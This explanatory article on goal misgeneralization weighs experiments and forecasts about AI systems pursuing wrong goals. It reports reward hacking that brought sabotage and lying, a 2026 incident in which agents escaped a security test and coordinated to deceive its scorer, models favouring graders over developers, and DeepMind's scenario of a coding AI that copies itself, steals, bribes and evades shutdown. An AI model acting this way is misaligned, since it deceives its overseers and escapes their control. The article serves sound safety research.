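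More training that rewards cheating would only strengthen the cheating, but MacDiarmid and colleagues could reduce the wider misbehaviour that came with it by changing the model's instructions. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that telling the model during training that it was allowed to exploit the scoring greatly reduced this misbehaviour, while strict warnings increased it. The game agents received no instructions, so there is no comparable result for them.

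A much-publicized incident in July 2026 probably belongs with reward hacking too. According to Faisal, OpenAI agents escaped from a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages about how to deceive the test's automatic scorer. The agents were clearly competent and pursuing the wrong goal. But a badly designed reward would teach a model to satisfy a scorer, so the incident can count as a CoinRun effect only if the rewards in training were sound.

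### Experiments that separate the goals

Two experiments published in July 2026 tested more directly how language models generalize from reward. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced a generalization failure. They taught a small model two ways of responding to multiple-choice questions. Under the name Alice, it answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, and under the name Bob it did the reverse. It used each name about half the time.

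The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on questions labelled A only, and it became Alice every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 percent on questions labelled A and fell from 40 percent to zero on those labelled B. The questions were identical under both labels, so the model had not lost the ability to answer them. Refusing to answer is hardly the competent pursuit of another goal, but in a variant the model replaced refusals with the letter after the correct one, which it could do reliably only if it knew the right answer. Reinforcement learning on one label again made results worse on the other.

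Barzdukas and colleagues explain the effect with a model in which training only changes the weights of fixed policies. If policy i has weight wᵢ and average reward rᵢ, and the whole mixture earns R on average, the score that determines its weight grows at the rate

wᵢ × (rᵢ − R)

A policy's score falls if it earns less than the average reward. When two policies earn the same maximum reward, the score of the one that starts with more weight rises faster. With weights of 0.6 and 0.3, it rises twice as fast. If this holds for real models, and text or an earlier stage of training has made a proxy rule more likely than the intended one, rewarding answers that fit both rules would widen the proxy's lead. The researchers stress that their setup is artificial. They did not teach the model any policy that answered everything correctly, so reinforcement learning could hardly have selected one.

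In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied a proxy that nobody had deliberately introduced. They cite the coin experiment and suggest that a language model may learn to do whatever it expects its grader (the program or model that scores its work) to reward. In training, this usually coincides with doing what the developers want, so the team needed a situation in which the two differ to tell them apart.

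They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles and textbook passages. In the first copy's texts, graders reward one style of code and the developers prefer another. In the second copy's texts, these preferences are reversed. If the first copy then uses the first style in 70 percent of its programs and the second copy uses it in 20 percent, the "grader gap" is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. Both styles are easy for a capable model, so a large gap would not suggest a loss of skill.

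In versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training, the gap tended to grow as training went on. Gaps between other authorities, such as users and the developers, stayed fairly constant. The later versions' honesty also depended much more on what they had read about graders, for example when a model could finish a task only by breaking a promise. OpenAI warns of a similar problem with monitoring, since a model that behaves well because it believes someone is watching may behave badly once it concludes that nobody is.

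This is the closest anyone has come to repeating the moved-coin test with a language model. Reinforcement learning strengthened the pursuit of a proxy, and the team could measure this by making the proxy conflict with the developers' wishes. It remains uncertain whether the original rewards were correct. If the graders in o3's training sometimes rewarded work that its developers would have rejected, following the grader was already the better strategy during training, and the growing gap would partly result from faulty rewards.

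## How forecasts of AI risk have used this evidence

Langosco and colleagues think that an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal may be more dangerous than one that breaks down, because it can reach arbitrarily bad states, not just cause accidents. They extend this argument to advanced AI systems, which might seek power or deceive their operators because doing so would help with many different goals. Their own agents did neither, and they state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization. The forecast therefore combines an experimental result with arguments from elsewhere, each with its own assumptions.

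### Where "arbitrarily bad" comes from

For this part of the argument, Langosco and colleagues cite *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), in which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a theorem without training any agents. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. A machine keeps improving a proxy that leaves out at least one of these attributes.

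Their example is a service that recommends videos or posts. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety of content and the well-being of the community. Overall value is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. With invented starting values of 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for the other two, the total is 16. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. As the machine shifts resources towards them, the total first rises to 20, when all four are at 5, and then falls to about 14, when revenue and engagement are at 7.1 and the other two are at zero.

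The loss is modest here because nothing can fall below zero. It becomes arbitrarily large only if the neglected attributes can fall far enough, gains elsewhere cannot offset the decline, and the machine keeps optimizing the same proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, at least in theory, people can benefit from the machine if they update its proxy at regular intervals.

The theorem is about an incomplete objective that designers wrote, whereas the CoinRun agent learned a wrong goal from a correct reward. That difference hardly affects the argument, which depends only on what the machine optimizes. A bigger problem for the comparison is that the CoinRun agent's skill could not make the outcome worse, since running skilfully to the wall and dying at the first monster both score zero.

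### Is incompetence safe?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give the newest formal version of the argument in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Under their conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe and the danger comes from extraordinary competence. They imagine a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network, which will probably fall over and lie there. A superintelligent robot that maximized an arbitrary reward would do everything it could to bring about highly rewarded outcomes, which might look nothing like the world we know.

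They also ask how much information about people's wishes an objective must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximize it. Their answer is a lower bound:

information ≥ d / a

Here d measures, in bits, how far safe performance exceeds what an arbitrary objective would achieve, and a is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. If safe performance is 0.5, an arbitrary objective achieves about 0.01, and a is one in a million, then d is about 2.3 and the designers must supply at least 2.3 million bits.

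That is less than 300 kilobytes, which any developer could supply. Marklund and colleagues reach their pessimistic conclusion by suggesting that a single outcome might take terabytes to specify and that designers might need to list millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second version allows for groups of outcomes that share the same value, but human preferences probably have much more structure than that.

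Their practical example is a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. If it acted at random, it would struggle to get even one change accepted. A capable agent rewarded for reducing outages might loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator that tests its code. This would be reward hacking, but an agent could use the same skills to pursue a misgeneralized goal.

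The random agent in this example is a poor model of a capability failure because nobody has put it in charge of anything. The agents that broke down in Amidar and Breakout had first played well. Similarly, a power company would give control of its grid only to an agent that had performed well, and if an unfamiliar situation then made that agent break down, it would already be running the grid.

### When better skills make things worse

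Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, add that improving an agent's abilities can increase the harm from a wrong goal. They consider an agent with two learned parts, one that predicts the results of actions and one that scores those results. Better predictions should make capability failures rarer, but they also help the agent plan more competently towards the wrong goal if the scores are biased.

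Ngo and colleagues argue that a very capable system could work out what its designers wanted without adopting that goal, because training selects goals for the reward they earn and for how easily the network learns them. Shah and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which an AI assistant learns to book restaurant tables when Alice wants to see her friends. During the pandemic, it knows that she prefers video calls, but it still tries to persuade her to go to a restaurant and falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch COVID.

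Ngo and colleagues need further assumptions to argue from such cases to a threat to humanity. The system must plan towards outcomes it represents internally, and its goals must apply over long periods and in unprecedented situations. It must also have situational awareness, which includes knowing that it is a trained system and which behaviour its supervisors are looking for. Such a system might behave well in training to protect its goals, then seek power once it was in use. Ngo and colleagues say the extent to which existing networks plan towards internal goals is an open question, and argue only that networks will do so much more over time.

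The game agents showed some of the necessary abilities:

| Ability | Why it would increase the danger | What the game agents showed |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range planning | The agent could find harmful strategies that it never used in training | The Sokoban network planned many moves ahead, but towards the intended goal |
| Persistence when blocked | Closing one route would not stop the agent | The maze agent found its way round walls, but nobody tested an agent against someone trying to stop it |
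| Knowledge of being overseen | The agent could behave well until it expected to get away with misbehaving | No sign of it |

The claim that proxy pursuit can be worse than breaking down doesn't depend on agents having any of these abilities. A skilled agent with a simple proxy can do serious harm if the proxy leads somewhere dangerous, as the anti-expert did on a small scale. A forecast that people will permanently lose control of AI depends on agents having something like all three. The sphere-following agent was far from having the third, since it kept following the wrong guide even though it could observe its penalties.

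Language models have come closer to what the forecast describes. In the most serious of Anthropic's 2026 security incidents, the model switched methods when one failed, and OpenAI's o3 increasingly did what it expected its grader to reward. But in both cases it is uncertain whether the training rewards were correct. The clearest evidence that a correct reward can produce a wrong goal still comes from agents that lack most of the abilities the forecast requires.

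### DeepMind's story about a coding system

Shah and colleagues at DeepMind describe how goal misgeneralization might lead to a catastrophe. In their scenario, a company trains an AI system to write pull requests (proposed changes to a program). Programmers compare pairs of requests, and their choices train a reward model. They merge the good requests into the program. The system becomes extremely useful, but its goal is to get people to click the "merge" button. As long as writing useful code is the best way to do that, the system behaves just as it would if its goal were to write useful code.

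The system also has internet access, and it learns online that researchers monitor it and would shut it down if it misbehaved. When it is confident that they won't notice, it breaks into other computers and runs copies of itself there. The copies steal billions of dollars, which the system uses to bribe people to merge its requests, whatever they contain. It also empties the bank accounts of anyone who tries to stop it.

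The DeepMind team calls this story speculative and expects that it is "quite implausible and will not happen as written". They also know of no concrete technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe, but that is little evidence of how likely one is. The story requires all three abilities in the table. It also counts as goal misgeneralization only if the programmers' comparisons were sound. If the programmers sometimes preferred code that merely looked good, the reward itself would have favoured winning approval over writing useful code.

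Shah and colleagues also argue, more abstractly, that an AI system doing what its designers intended would behave identically in training to a deceptive one trying to avoid being shut down. The training score therefore can't determine which of them results. Inductive bias will typically favour one, but the team's theory doesn't predict which.

Their paper also suggests how small failures could spread. Many features of the world stay the same throughout training, such as the absence of a major war. If one of them changed, a few AI systems might fail and alter the world further, which could cause others to fail. Such a cascade could start with breakdowns as well as with proxy pursuit.

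### The opposing forecast: industrial accidents

Sohl-Dickstein expects AI failures to pose risks closer to industrial accidents or misinformation than to a takeover, because under the hot mess theory more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. The usual story of catastrophe assumes instead that a superintelligent AI would be "supercoherent", meaning that it would pursue one goal far more consistently than any person or institution does. Sohl-Dickstein also thinks that incoherence would be obvious at every stage of development, whereas a coherent system with a subtly wrong goal might seem cooperative until it turned on people.

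The original evidence was a small survey of scientists whom Sohl-Dickstein knew. Some of them listed 60 animals, people, organizations and machine learning models. Five then ranked the whole list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence. Within each category, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. But the six disagreed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot. People may also judge a clever agent incoherent because they can't follow its reasons.

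Even if the hot mess theory is right, a less coherent system can be more dangerous. Sohl-Dickstein points out that a system's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it uses coherently. With invented numbers, a system with a capability of 10 that uses 80 percent of it coherently has an effective capability of 8, while a later system with a capability of 100 that uses only 40 percent coherently has an effective capability of 40. The reply *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* argues that it is more useful to ask how much influence a system has on its environment than how coherent it is. Humans, the theory's main example of a hot mess, have had a great deal of influence on their environment.

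In 2026, Hägele and colleagues repeated the forecast, citing their own measurements, in which language models' errors became less consistent on longer tasks. They imagine a severe industrial accident in which an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

Hägele and colleagues' forecast is also narrower than the phrase "industrial accidents" suggests, because it concerns only goals that nobody trained for. They say that the coherent pursuit of badly chosen training goals remains a problem. They worry that a wrong training objective could come to cause most of the error as models become more capable, because the other sources of error would shrink towards zero. Failures would then become more consistent.

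RobertM points out in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that a model might coherently pursue goals that conflict with people's interests even if its error is nearly all variance, for example with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001.

### Do small game agents say anything about advanced AI?

Some people who doubt this evidence are also worried about AI. In the *Appendices* to a 2022 essay on how AI development could lead to a takeover, Ajeya Cotra compares researchers to aliens who expect a human spaceship and experiment on mice to learn whether to fear the humans. Cotra hoped researchers could learn more from small AI models than the aliens could from mice, but was "fairly unmoved" by the experiments that researchers had cited, because models at the time lacked the creativity and situational awareness that the feared behaviour requires.

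Cotra also doubts that varied training, which helped the CoinRun agents to pursue the coin, would work for a very capable system. The *Appendices* accept that it might correct an agent that follows colour instead of shape, but a very capable system would still know that people were training it. Varied training might even make things worse, because simple habits such as being honest and helpful would work less reliably, and the system would gain more by working out how to maximize its reward in each new case.

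*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) describes the examples of goal misgeneralization as sparse, open to interpretation and not harmful in themselves. It suggests this may be because the problem will never affect AI systems to a harmful degree, or because it will do so only once they are more goal-directed. These explanations lead to opposite forecasts, and experiments on weak agents cannot easily distinguish them. The review finds much stronger evidence for specification gaming.

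The forum post *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* argues that existing arguments about scheming AI provide almost no evidence that language models trained first on text and then on human feedback will become intrinsically unsafe. It does not cover systems deliberately trained to be autonomous agents. This is now a large exception because developers do train such agents.

*Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks* (Dung, 2023) argues that we can learn about future risks from present systems. Language models and game-playing agents are already sometimes misaligned, and Dung argues that misalignment can be hard to detect, predict and remedy, and doesn't depend on a particular design. Dung expects more capable systems to be harder to align and potentially more harmful. But the game-playing agents in this argument exploited faulty rewards, so they are weak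 evidence that agents learn wrong goals from correct rewards.

A commenter on *What misalignment looks like as capabilities scale* says that weak versions of goal misgeneralization already happen all the time, from toy experiments to commercial systems used on data that differs from their training data. But that difference is only a distribution shift, which can just as easily make a system break down as pursue the wrong goal.

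Ngo and colleagues argue that researchers shouldn't wait for clear evidence, because neural networks are hard to inspect, new behaviours can appear with little warning, and progress is fast. These are good reasons to study the danger early, but they don't make the game results more informative about advanced systems.

### How much depends on the share of failures

A simple calculation shows what a forecaster would need from the experiments:

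expected harm = chance of a consequential shift × chance of failure × (s × H₁ + (1 − s) × H₂)

Here s is the share of failures that are proxy pursuit, and H₁ and H₂ are the average harms from proxy pursuit and from a breakdown. All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that the chance of a consequential shift is 20 percent, the chance of failure after such a shift is 50 percent, and proxy pursuit causes 100 units of harm while a breakdown causes 1.

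| Invented figures | 5% of failures are proxy pursuit | 50% of failures are proxy pursuit |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm from proxy pursuit | 0.5 | 5 |
| Expected harm from breakdowns | 0.095 | 0.05 |
| Total | 0.595 | 5.05 |

Changing only the share of failures that involve proxy pursuit increases the expected harm about 8.5 times, even though the agent fails equally often. Even when 95 percent of failures are breakdowns, proxy pursuit causes 84 percent of the expected harm. So even if Sohl-Dickstein is right that most failures will be breakdowns, proxy pursuit could still matter more.

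That conclusion depends on the hundredfold difference in harm, which is based on arguments rather than measurements. If a breakdown could also do 100 units of harm, as a meltdown might, the expected harm would be 10 regardless of the share. No experiment has measured the share for consequential shifts either, and in games it depends heavily on which shifts the researchers choose.

The numbers in the formula also don't change independently. Suppose that better training halves the chance of failure from 50 to 25 percent, but prevents only breakdowns. Proxy pursuit's share of failures then rises from 5 to 10 percent, and the expected harm falls only from about 0.6 to 0.55. If the agent's better skills also turned enough of the remaining breakdowns into proxy pursuit to raise that share to 50 percent, the expected harm would rise to about 2.5, although the agent would fail half as often as before.
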